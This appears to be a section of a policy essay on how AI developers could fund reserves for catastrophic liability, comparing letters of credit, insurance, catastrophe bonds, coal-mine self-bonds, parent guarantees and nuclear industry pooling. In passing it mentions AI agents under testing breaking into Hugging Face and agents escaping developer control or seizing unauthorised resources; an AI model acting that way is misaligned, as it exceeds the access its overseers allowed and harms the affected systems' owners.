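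An investor can also make a binding promise to supply capital later, as investors in private equity funds routinely do. When the company calls for the money, the investor has to send it, often within two weeks, in return for shares. This is the promise most likely to fail along with the developer. The contract may release the investor if the company's condition has become materially worse, which it would have after a $2 billion claim. Under American bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company also generally can't make anyone honour a contract to lend it money or buy its shares. A promise to pay a victims' trust directly, whether or not the investor received shares, should avoid most of these problems. Investors would charge far more for it, since they might get nothing back.

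| Promise | Who pays, and who bears the loss | What triggers payment | Likely speed | What can defeat the claim | Collateral from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of credit | The bank pays, then recovers the money from the developer | Documents that match the letter's terms | About a week | Expiry, faulty documents, serious fraud | Often, if the developer is weak |
| Surety bond | The surety pays, then recovers the money from the developer | The developer's failure to meet an obligation | Weeks to months, or years if the surety disputes it | The developer's own defences, changes to the obligation, cancellation | Often, and sometimes after signing |
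| Liability insurance | The insurer | A judgment or settlement that the policy covers | Years for damages, sooner for legal fees | Exclusions, wrong answers in the application, late claims | Usually none, except for a large deductible |
| Catastrophe bond | The investors, from money already paid in | An event defined in the contract | Weeks if measured, years if a court decides | Damage that does not meet the definition | None, but a high yearly payment |
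| Investor's capital commitment | The investor, usually in return for shares | A call from the company or the regulator | About two weeks | Release clauses, the developer's bankruptcy, the investor's own losses | None |

All five are capped at $500 million. The shops would have to collect the other $1.5 billion from the developer, if it still had the money.

### The hazardous-waste menu

A law can remove many of these weaknesses by specifying the wording of the promise. The US Environmental Protection Agency does this for hazardous waste. The owner of a landfill or treatment plant must prove that it can pay to close the site safely. It can do so with a trust fund, a surety bond, a letter of credit, an insurance policy or, if its finances are strong enough, a guarantee based on its own accounts or those of a related company. It can also combine several of the instruments provided by outside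 parties. The agency publishes the text of the documents, and the owner may fill in the blanks but not change the terms.

The most useful terms cover what happens when the bank or insurer wants to withdraw. A letter of credit must last at least a year and renew automatically. If the bank decides not to renew, it must give 120 days' notice to both the owner and the agency. The owner then has 90 days to find a replacement that the agency will accept. If the owner can't find one, the agency uses the 30 days left before the letter expires to draw the money and put it in a trust that the owner had to set up at the start. Without these terms, a bank could withdraw its promise just as the owner was running out of money.

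The agency is similarly strict about closure insurance. An insurer can cancel only for unpaid premiums, and again must give 120 days' notice. If the owner enters bankruptcy or the agency orders the site to close during that period, the policy stays in force. A developer's insurance should have the same protection, because a company in trouble may well stop paying premiums, and an incident could follow within weeks.

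The rules work less well for people the site injures. An owner must have cover of at least $1 million for each sudden accident and $2 million a year, with legal defence costs on top. To claim on a letter of credit, a victim must produce either a certificate that the owner has also signed or a final court judgment. The same kind of letter pays quickly for closing a site, because the agency decides when to draw on it, but could take years to pay for a disputed injury. In an AI reserve, it would be better to let the regulator draw the money into a trust after a serious incident and let the trustee decide who receives it.

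The comparison with landfills holds for the wording of promises, since a bank would have the same reasons to abandon a failing AI developer as a failing landfill owner. It doesn't hold for the amount, because an engineer can estimate the cost of capping a landfill and update the figure every year, but nobody can inspect an AI model and put a price on the damage it might do. California can also withhold a permit from a landfill owner or a driverless car company, but not from a frontier developer.

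### Solvency II and uncalled money

The hazardous-waste rules let an owner rely entirely on promises. Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers, is more cautious. It sets two requirements, the larger of which, the solvency capital requirement, should let an insurer survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. An insurer that falls below the smaller one, the minimum capital requirement, will lose its licence unless it quickly restores its capital.

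Under Solvency II, an insurer can count some money it has not yet received, called "ancillary own funds", towards the larger requirement. This includes share capital that investors have promised but not paid, letters of credit, guarantees and other binding commitments. The supervisor must approve each item first. It considers whether the other party is able and willing to pay, whether any condition in the contract could block payment, and what happened when the insurer called for money in the past.

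Even approved promises rank below money. Solvency II sorts capital into three tiers, and a promise can be in Tier 2 at best. Tier 1 must cover at least half of the larger of the two capital requirements, and Tier 3 must cover less than 15 per cent of it. Promises don't count towards the smaller one, the minimum. Once an investor pays the promised money, it can move into a higher tier.

A similar split for an AI developer might combine a $10 billion requirement with a $4 billion minimum that promises don't count towards. A developer might have $5 billion in Treasury bills, $3.5 billion in strong letters of credit and a $3 billion promise from investors that the regulator has put in the lowest tier. About $1.5 billion of the investors' promise would count, so the developer would just reach $10 billion. If it then spent $2 billion on an incident, it would have $3 billion in Treasury bills and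 would be below the minimum. The regulator could then require it to call in some of the promised money while the banks and investors could still pay.

The split would make the reserve cheaper. Replacing half of a $10 billion reserve with letters of credit at 1.5 per cent would cut its yearly cost from $800 million to $475 million. The small developer in the earlier example, which paid $32 million a year to hold $200 million, would pay $19 million if a bank covered half for a 3 per cent fee, or 3.8 per cent of its revenue instead of 6.4 per cent. It would save nothing if the bank demanded full cash collateral.

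A new AI regulator would lack insurance supervisors' experience in approving these promises, so it would have good reason to start with a lower limit on them than the half that Solvency II allows.

### How much AI cover is for sale

Either set of rules is useful only if someone will make the promise, and insurers currently offer frontier developers very little cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a repost of the article, adds that another person familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) repeats the $300 million figure, which was still the best available a year later. That amount would meet 3 per cent of a $10 billion reserve.

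Specialist AI policies are smaller still, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". As a seller of AI insurance, he benefits if people believe it is scarce, but brokers give a similar account.

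Insurers seem less worried about one large claim than about thousands of claims at once. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but could not afford one mistake by an AI provider that hit thousands of their customers.

Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a total loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and $250 million would almost certainly be enough to cover them. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and a single flaw would hit them all, the average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. LawAI points out that volatile losses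 force insurers to hold more capital, which limits how much cover they can sell.

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026, all for general liability policies. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests. Insurers have so far withdrawn less cover than these numbers suggest. AIG, for example, obtained the right to use an exclusion but said it had no plans to do so. The exclusions also affect the handful of companies that develop AI less than those that use it.

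For a reserve, the larger problem is that most policies don't mention AI. Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks are "silent", meaning the policy neither promises to cover AI losses nor excludes them. Silence can favour the customer, because the insurer has no AI exclusion to rely on. But old policy wording is poorly suited to an agent that escapes its developer's control. CSIS notes that a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover a rogue agent at all.

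Policies written for AI have gaps too. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover a model only if the customer has listed it and uses it for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. No frontier developer can fully explain its models, so an insurer could use the second kind of exclusion to reject almost any claim against one. A reserve law should count only policies that expressly cover harm by the developer's models. That should include models still in testing, because OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face.

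Besides warning that some catastrophes could exceed the whole insurance industry's capacity, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it may be unable to get some AI cover on reasonable terms, "leaving us exposed to potentially significant uninsured losses" (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Such warnings tend to be gloomy because companies write them to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Still, Anthropic has presumably talked to insurers, and a regulator would find it hard to argue that the cover was readily available.

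Insurance for AI data centres is plentiful. Aon (2026) offers their owners up to $2.5 billion of cover for construction, property damage and lost business. Insurers have long experience of fires and floods, and the loss from a burnt data centre is limited to the cost of replacing it and the income lost in the meantime. The same programme offers at most $100 million for harm to third parties, and none of that cover applies in the United States.

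With so little insurance for sale, OpenAI considered insuring itself by setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had then raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored using a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive adds no outside money unless it buys cover from other insurers. If it held $1 billion of Treasury bills in a trust, the regulator could count them as readily available funds, but if it had lent that money back to the developer, its promise to pay claims would be worth only as much as the developer's own.

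### AI catastrophe bonds

Investors in financial markets have far more money than insurers do. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026), Reti and Weil proposed using some of it by having developers issue catastrophe bonds that would pay out after an AI disaster. Regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount of these bonds as a condition of a licence.

Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger for payment. A court award against the developer would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow fast payment but might not match the damage. Using total losses from AI across the industry would avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but careful developers would pay for losses caused by careless ones. Reti and Weil think a combination may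 work best at first. A measurable event would move the money into escrow, and the victims would receive it once a court confirmed liability.

They assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year on average. Because the risk is new and hard to estimate, investors would want a return several times larger:

yearly return = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The return would also depend on an independent index of the developer's safety practices, so a safer developer would pay less. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil call this a minimum and think legal requirements and growing confidence could expand the market to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

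Those returns make the bonds more expensive than idle cash. A $500 million bond would cost a developer $50 million to $70 million a year, compared with $40 million for keeping $500 million in Treasury bills. In return, the investors would lose the $500 million after a disaster instead of the developer. At a 2 per cent expected loss, that protection is worth $10 million a year, which reduces the net cost to between $40 million and $60 million. So on the paper's figures, a developer with ample cash would have little reason to use the bonds unless it was very averse to risk or the law gave extra credit for them.

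In the payment network case, a trigger that depended on a court ruling would leave the shops waiting for years. The three-year bond might mature first, so the contract would need to require that the investors' money be held until the case ended. A measurable trigger might pay out when it shouldn't, or fail to pay out when it should. OpenAI's agents seem to have done little damage at Hugging Face, so a trigger based on unauthorised access might have paid out hundreds of millions of dollars for a small loss. Combining the two triggers would prevent unjustified payouts, but not the delay. It would also ensure that the money was still there when the case ended, even if the developer had gone bankrupt.

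A $500 million bond would cover a quarter of the shops' $2 billion. The developer would then have no cover for a second incident until it sold another bond, and it would be looking for buyers just after the previous ones had lost all the money they put in. At the paper's prices, $10 billion of cover would cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year. That much cover would equal about 40 per cent of the catastrophe bonds issued in 2025, a record $25.6 billion according to Patria.cz.

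It is uncertain whether investors would buy catastrophe bonds that cover AI disasters. They like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI disaster would probably bring down AI shares as well. They suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. Singh reports in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that bonds for data centres are under discussion, with up to $1 billion of cover each, but these would mainly insure against earthquakes and hurricanes. Cyberattacks are a closer comparison. Evans (2026) reported in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* that by early September nobody had issued a cyber catastrophe bond in 2026 in the standard form for large institutional investors, which he attributed to conditions in the wider insurance market.

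That gap also weakens one of the proposal's arguments. Reti and Weil say that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk of catastrophe was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But the bonds might also fail to sell because ordinary insurance was cheap that year, or because investors' lawyers disliked the definition of the trigger.

Liability claims are closer still to AI harm, but deals that expose investors to them are hard to complete. The lawyer Brad Adderley worked on four or five in 2025, and only two came to market, according to Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026). He blames the time they take and uncertainty about the largest possible losses. He adds that a traditional reinsurer can take on more risk with the same capital, while investors in this market must put up every dollar of cover in advance.

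### Letting developers write the trigger

A variant called AI risk bonds would let each developer define its own payout event before selling the bond. Proponents argue that no regulator could list every way an AI system might misbehave, and that any list would soon be out of date. Independent auditors would assess the developer and its definition, and investors would demand a higher return if they had doubts about either. If the event occurred, the money in escrow would go directly to the victims.

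The proponents support this with a small model. An investor can earn a safe return r or buy the bond, which pays R if there is no payout event and nothing if there is one. The bond's return settles at the point where the investor is indifferent between the two:

(1 − p) × u(R) = u(r), where u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

Here p is the investor's estimate of the chance of a payout, and a measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If a is 1 and the safe return is 4 per cent, the bond has to pay 7.8 per cent when p is 2 per cent and 14.1 per cent when p is 5 per cent. The developer can therefore save money by making a disaster less likely. It can also save money by disclosing more about its systems, provided investors expect results better than the trigger level, because greater certainty makes a very bad outcome seem less likely.

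But the developer can also reduce p by choosing an event that will almost never happen. A bond that paid only if an AI system caused 10,000 deaths in a day would be very safe for investors, so they would accept a low return. It would be useless to victims such as the shops in the payment network case. The proponents expect the market to penalise weak definitions, but investors have no reason to object to a definition that protects their own money. If these bonds counted towards a reserve, the law would have to set the trigger. That would remove the developer's freedom to write it, which is the main difference between these bonds and Reti and Weil's version.

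A well-written trigger could help with a disputed claim, since the trustee could pay without deciding whether the developer was at fault. Someone would still have to decide whether the event had occurred, and investors facing a total loss would have a strong reason to contest that decision. Like any other catastrophe bond, a risk bond can pay only the money in escrow, so it would not cover losses above its limit.

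### Compulsory liability insurance

Six months later, Weil (2026) made the case for a different instrument, insurance, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. He criticises bills such as the FRONTIER Act, under which developers would choose and pay their own auditors. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. An insurer would have a stronger reason to be accurate, because it would lose money if it underestimated the risk. Whether insurers make their customers safer is a separate question from whether they would pay claims.

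Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, and insurers would judge each developer's risk. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the risk and the price after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights. Even when insured, the developer would remain legally liable for its harms.

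Weil limits the requirement to the "insurable layer", his term for harms that private capital can pay for, but doesn't put a figure on it. For larger losses, he suggests making every frontier developer pay a share, as American nuclear operators must. He also suggests adding a public backstop like the one for terrorism insurance, under which the government shares extreme losses up to a total of $100 billion a year. Some catastrophes would exceed even that. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

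If the developer were small, the shops in the payment network case would be better off under this plan, because an insurer would owe up to $500 million even if the developer had nothing left. But compulsory insurance doesn't settle who caused the shutdown, and the insurer would have its own reason to fight the claim. Laws on compulsory cover can help by letting victims sue the insurer directly and forbidding it to refuse them because of the developer's mistakes, such as a wrong answer in the insurance application. The insurer could then pay the victims and seek repayment from the developer. For the remaining $1.5 billion, the shops would depend on the developer's own money or on Weil's further layers, which Congress would have to create separately.

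The hardest question for Weil is whether insurers would sell the cover. He argues that developers have had little reason to insure against losses that would bankrupt them anyway, so a legal requirement would create the missing demand. That may be true of the very largest losses. But Lewin-Smith's account suggests that developers already want cover in the billions and insurers don't supply it, and that a legal duty to buy would not by itself persuade an insurer to risk its capital.

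Weil replies that insurers have priced new risks before, including satellites and nuclear reactors, by charging more where the evidence was thin. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, since insurers suffered massive losses when they began selling it, according to Semafor, and CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature. If a legislature demanded $10 billion of cover in 2027, developers probably couldn't buy it, and the regulator would have to waive the rule or stop them from operating. Weil is comfortable with a high premium slowing a developer down, because the price reflects the developer's risk, but a developer that can't get cover at any price learns nothing about how risky it is.

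A legislature could instead start with the cover insurers already sell and raise the amount as the market grows. Insurance would then be a minor part of the largest developers' reserves. Even the $500 million that Kalinich thought insurers could absorb from one company is 5 per cent of a $10 billion requirement. For a small developer with a $200 million requirement, a $50 million specialist policy would supply a quarter of it, and the developer would not have to post collateral or reimburse the insurer after a claim.

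## Should promises from the developer itself, its parent or its competitors count?

A developer's own promise to pay for an incident costs it almost nothing, and a promise from a rich parent company or a group of rivals might cost the developer just as little. Banks and insurers charge for their promises because they may have to pay. But a developer is most likely to break its promise when an incident has left it short of cash, and the same incident could also hurt its parent and its rivals.

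### The financial test

Some laws let a firm guarantee its own obligations if it passes a financial test, which uses its accounts to show that it is strong enough to pay. The best-documented failure of such a test is in American coal mining. Federal law requires surface miners, who strip away soil and rock to reach the coal, to restore the land afterwards. They must also post a bond that the state can use to pay for the work if they don't do it. A state may accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, usually with no collateral.

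The federal regulator, the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), set the minimum standards in *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983). A company needed five years of continuous operation. It also needed a bond rating of A or better, a tangible net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of plant and equipment. Tangible net worth is what a company owns minus what it owes, excluding goodwill, patent rights and similar assets. A company's self-bonds could not exceed 25 per cent of its tangible net worth, so a company worth $4 billion by this measure could promise up to $1 billion.

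OSMRE had tried a stricter version in 1979, with a limit of one-sixth of net worth and a mortgage or similar claim on the company's property. Industry groups sued, arguing that the rules unduly favoured large operators, and OSMRE suspended most of them in 1981. According to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), by Congress's auditors at GAO, OSMRE wanted the 1983 test to be simple enough that states would not need to hire financial experts. It also noted that some coal companies were then so financially sound that bankruptcy was unlikely.

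### What happened to the coal companies

Three of the largest American coal producers filed for bankruptcy: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Alpha had about $676 million of self-bonds, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. Agrees to Clean-up Deal with Alpha Natural Resources*. Insurance Journal's *Arch Coal Agrees to Fund Mine Cleanups to Exit Bankruptcy* (2016) reports $485.5 million for Arch, and Rucinski (2016) reports $1.2 billion for Peabody.

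| Company | Self-bonds at bankruptcy | Money that states could claim first during the bankruptcy | What replaced the self-bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $676 million, of which $411 million in Wyoming | $61 million in Wyoming | Other guarantees in Wyoming; some self-bonds remained in West Virginia |
| Arch | $485.5 million in Wyoming | Up to $75 million | Mostly surety bonds |
| Peabody | $1.2 billion | $176 million across three states | $1.26 billion of surety bonds and $14.5 million in an Indiana bond pool |

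The financial test had several weaknesses. Arch and Peabody qualified through subsidiaries, according to Cohn (2018) in *Now is the time to end self-bonding*, a report for a network of community groups in the western coalfields. The subsidiaries looked healthy on paper, but the parents had pledged them as collateral for their own debts, so they went bankrupt on the same day as their parents. The test also relied on companies' own valuations of their mines. After its bankruptcy, Peabody cut its estimate of the value of its land and coal from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion. A state could not easily check the 25 per cent limit, because it might not know what the company had promised to other states.

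Regulators had no good way to act by the time they noticed the danger. In 2015 Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to replace its $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy without replacing them, and cited pressure from Wyoming and West Virginia as one of the causes. Wyoming could have stopped Alpha from mining, but that would have cut off the income that might pay for the clean-up. So the state let Alpha keep mining without a valid bond and accepted first claim on $61 million. GAO reports that Alpha replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the original order.

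Arch got a similar deal, according to the Associated Press's *Wyoming, Arch Coal reach bankruptcy bonding deal*. Peabody told the court that replacing its self-bonds would use up all its available cash. This is plausible, since it had $636 million. In all three cases the states secured about 15 per cent of what the companies had promised them. If the companies had closed for good in 2016, taxpayers would probably have paid for much of the rest.

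That didn't happen, because all three reorganised and carried on mining. Under its exit plan, Arch had 15 days to replace every self-bond. *Peabody Energy exits chapter 11 in less than a year* (2017), by Peabody's lawyers Jones Day, describes that company's replacement bonds. West Virginia accepted a weaker arrangement from Alpha. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *DEP Reaches Agreement in Principle with Alpha Natural Resources* lists $39 million in letters of credit or cash, but much of the rest was Alpha's promise to contribute $109 million over ten years and then half of any spare cash flow. Four months after the court approved Alpha's plan, the company revealed $100 million of expenses it had not accounted for. The state sued, and West Virginia Public Broadcasting reports that the state won extra security, including Alpha's headquarters (worth $6.3 million) and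 a $4 million letter of credit.

Other people did lose money in coal bankruptcies. Macey and Salovaara (2019), in *Bankruptcy as Bailout*, calculate that four large coal companies used bankruptcy to shed almost $5.2 billion of environmental and retirement obligations between 2012 and 2017. Much of this was health care for retired miners, so the figure does not measure unpaid self-bonds. The companies often moved the obligations into a weak subsidiary first. In 2007 Peabody spun off Patriot Coal with 13 per cent of Peabody's coal reserves and 40 per cent of its health-care obligations, and Patriot later went bankrupt twice.

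Replacing self-bonds cost less than the industry had feared. In 2016 Cloud Peak Energy, a producer that was still solvent, replaced its self-bonds with surety bonds that needed collateral of only 15 per cent of their face amount. A year later the sureties lowered this to 5.5 per cent. Cloud Peak went bankrupt in 2019, but by then Wyoming held promises from the sureties. The time to replace a company's own promise is evidently while the company is healthy, although that is also when the company can argue most convincingly that no replacement is needed.

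GAO advised Congress to abolish self-bonding. About $1.2 billion of self-bonds remained in 2017. Cohn found that the western companies still using them in 2018 generally had good credit ratings. A test based only on ratings might therefore have worked better than one that also accepted net worth.

### Would an AI developer pass?

For a $10 billion reserve, the coal test would require a tangible net worth of $40 billion. Other tests are stricter. Arizona's test for mine clean-up, reproduced by the Idaho Department of Lands (2020), requires tangible net worth of at least six times the cost, or $60 billion here. The federal rule on offshore oil spills, reposted as CustomsMobile's *What financial test procedures must I use*, allows self-insurance based on net worth for at most a tenth of shareholders' equity, so a developer would need at least $100 billion in equity.

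Anthropic's bonds have a BB+ rating, so it would fail a test that required an A. It might do much better on a test based on its balance sheet. The coal rules let a company owe up to 2.5 times its net worth. Accountants don't usually record a contract to buy computing power as a liability until the supplier delivers the computing power, so most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments could be missing from the calculation. Any financial test for AI developers would have to include them.

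Even a better test would rely on financial accounts that are weeks or months old. Regulators acted too late on coal even though the industry declined over several years. An AI developer could pass the test in March, cause a catastrophe in April and lose its customers and its access to credit within days. A cautious law would therefore not count a developer's own promise towards its reserve.

### Two pledges that AI developers made

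The coal companies wanted to keep mining but could not afford to replace their promises. Promises from AI developers have weakened even when the companies had plenty of money.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over the next four years, and set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's share had never come close to 20 per cent. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute".

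In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the pledge as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". That could include much work that the Superalignment team would never have done. It is hard to say whether OpenAI has broken its pledge, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company doesn't appear to have published any accounts of its safety computing. The original pledge was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total shrinks as the company grows. If OpenAI now has ten times as much computing power, that share is only 2 per cent.

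Anthropic changed its pledge openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 a new version removed that commitment, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the change withdrew the promise for when rivals are close behind, which is when a pause would hurt the company most.

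Neither pledge was a promise to pay victims, and no outsider had a clear right to enforce either one. A legally binding promise would name an amount, a date and a regulator that could sue if the developer didn't pay, and the developer could not change it alone. SB 53 doesn't meet that standard, because a developer may rewrite its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

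Making the promise binding would protect against a developer changing its mind, but not against it running out of money. Self-bonds were binding contracts too, and Wyoming could still secure only 15 per cent of what Alpha and Arch owed it. A solvent developer that is willing to make a binding promise of $10 billion can put the $10 billion in a trust instead. If it objects that it needs the money for something else, the regulator has learned that the money may not be there later.

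### Guarantees from a parent

A parent company isn't normally responsible for its subsidiary's debts, so its guarantee gives victims a claim they would not otherwise have. The guarantee is most valuable when the parent earns its money from other businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google, earns most of its revenue from advertising and could probably pay for an AI incident that would ruin an independent developer. If Google is the legal developer of its models, though, its own promise is only a self-guarantee, and a law should count Alphabet's guarantee instead.

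Some developers have no parent that could provide a reliable guarantee. The non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, so its guarantee would lose value along with the company. Alphabet and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, but that doesn't make them responsible for its debts.

Accepting parent guarantees would favour developers with rich parent companies. The table shows the yearly cost of a $10 billion reserve under three rules, assuming as before that idle money costs 8 per cent a year and a letter of credit 1.5 per cent.

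| Rule | Independent developer | Developer with a strong parent |
|---|---|---|
| Only readily available funds count | $800 million | $800 million |
| Promises from banks or parents can cover half | $475 million | $400 million |
| Promises from banks or parents can cover everything | $150 million | Almost nothing |

For a company of Anthropic's size, even the largest gap, $150 million a year, is only about 0.2 per cent of revenue. A small independent developer could suffer more. The developer in the earlier example would still pay at least $32 million a year if its bank demanded full cash collateral, while a similar company inside a large group might pay nothing.

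Part of this advantage is fair. Victims of a company with a strong parent are more likely to receive their money, so a bank would charge that company less, though it would still charge something. The state could likewise charge the parent a yearly fee for its guarantee, perhaps 0.3 per cent, or $30 million on $10 billion. It could also require every developer to hold the same minimum in readily available funds. With both rules, the parent's remaining advantage would mostly reflect its lower risk.

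The coal cases suggest some terms for the guarantee. The regulator should test the accounts of the company at the top of the group, since Arch and Peabody could use those of a subsidiary in the middle. The guarantee should survive a sale or spin-off until the developer has replaced it. Otherwise, a parent that expected trouble could escape the guarantee by spinning off the developer, as Peabody spun off Patriot. The parent should also have to tell the regulator about its guarantees elsewhere, so that it can't promise the same $10 billion to California, New York and the European Union.

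### How nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents

American nuclear plants have relied on promises from competitors since 1975. The system comes from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it compares, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

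If a large reactor had an accident, the money would come in this order:

1. The operator's insurers would pay the first $500 million. Every large plant must carry this much private cover.
2. Every operator in the country would then pay an equal share of the remaining claims for each of its reactors, including the operator that had the accident. The limit is about $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5 per cent for legal costs, and no operator has to pay more than about $24.7 million per reactor in a year.
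3. If an operator failed to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would pay in its place and recover the money later. FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements* reproduces the rule.
4. If the claims were larger still, Congress would decide whether to provide more. The operators' liability would end there.

These amounts date from the latest inflation adjustment, in 2023, and the next is due in 2028. With about 95 reactors, the operators' payments would total about $15 billion, or nearly $16 billion with the 5 per cent for legal costs. But the yearly limit for the whole industry is about $2.3 billion, so covering a $10 billion accident would take about four years. No accident has yet needed these payments. The worst in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to roughly $71 million of claims and legal costs, which the insurers paid.

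An operator has to prove every year that it could pay its share. NRC's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums* (1977) accepts six forms of proof:

- a surety bond
- a letter of credit
- a revolving credit or term loan arrangement
- government securities in escrow
- a certified financial statement showing enough cash flow within three months, a cash reserve, or a mixture of the two
- another guarantee that the NRC has approved

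The financial statement is a financial test, but it is better than the coal industry's because it measures cash rather than the value of a mine. The amounts are also small for the companies involved. A reactor that sells 8 million megawatt-hours a year at $40 each takes in $320 million, so the largest yearly payment is about 8 per cent of its revenue. Under the same test, Anthropic could have shown about $2.2 billion of operating cash flow in an average quarter of 2026. OpenAI, which seems to have been losing money on its operations early in the year, would have had to rely on its cash balance.

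For nuclear accidents, European countries rely on governments for money that the United States would collect from the operator's competitors. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. This is much less than the US system provides, but it doesn't depend on the financial health of the nuclear industry.

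### Two proposals for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) applies the nuclear model to AI. A frontier developer would be liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove fault, and could claim only from the developer, not from its suppliers or customers. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap their liability. Trout suggests a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful. He leaves larger losses to the government.

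Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity, and he suggests that developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A nuclear mutual already exists. He doesn't propose calling on competitors after an accident. If six AI developers each paid $500 million a year into a mutual, it would take more than three years to collect $10 billion, even with no claims. The money already in the mutual could compensate victims, but the value of a right to demand more from the members after an accident would depend on their ability to pay.

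Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would rely on that kind of right. He models his plan on the state associations that make insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer. If a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. The amount that developer i owes would be

wᵢ × (H − A)

where H is the harm, A is what the responsible developer can pay, and wᵢ is developer i's share. The shares would depend on riskiness, which a formula could estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. If the harm were $100 billion and the responsible developer could pay $40 billion, a rival with a 30 per cent share would owe $18 billion and one with a 5 per cent share would owe $3 billion.

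The plan needs a rule for when the rivals start to pay. Friedman's simplest option is to wait until the responsible developer can pay no more, since this gives it the strongest reason to be careful. But victims could then wait years for a bankruptcy court to work out what was left. He also considers having rivals pay once the developer has paid a fixed amount or a percentage of what it can afford, or when a public authority decides they should. If rivals paid before the developer ran out of money, their payments could be loans that it had to repay. For a reserve, a fixed amount seems best because it would release money soonest, and the loans would preserve some of the developer's incentive to be careful.

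Friedman accepts that shared liability depends on courts finding developers liable. In a dispute like the one over the Hugging Face attack, the developer's competitors would owe nothing until a court had ruled, and they would have reasons to fight the claim, as insurers would.

### Six developers instead of 95 reactors

Price-Anderson works partly because so many reactors share the cost. If one of six frontier developers had an accident, the other five would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same $15 billion. Even spread over the nuclear schedule of about six and a half years, that is roughly $470 million a year. Anthropic could easily pay that, but it would take almost all the revenue of a developer that brings in $500 million a year.

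Friedman's shares would only partly protect the small developer. In the $100 billion example, its 5 per cent share was $3 billion, or six years of its revenue. One company's accident could then bankrupt another that had done nothing wrong, and the remaining rivals would have to pay more. A cap on each developer's payment would stop one bankruptcy from leading to others, as it does for reactors, but victims would not receive the amount above the cap.

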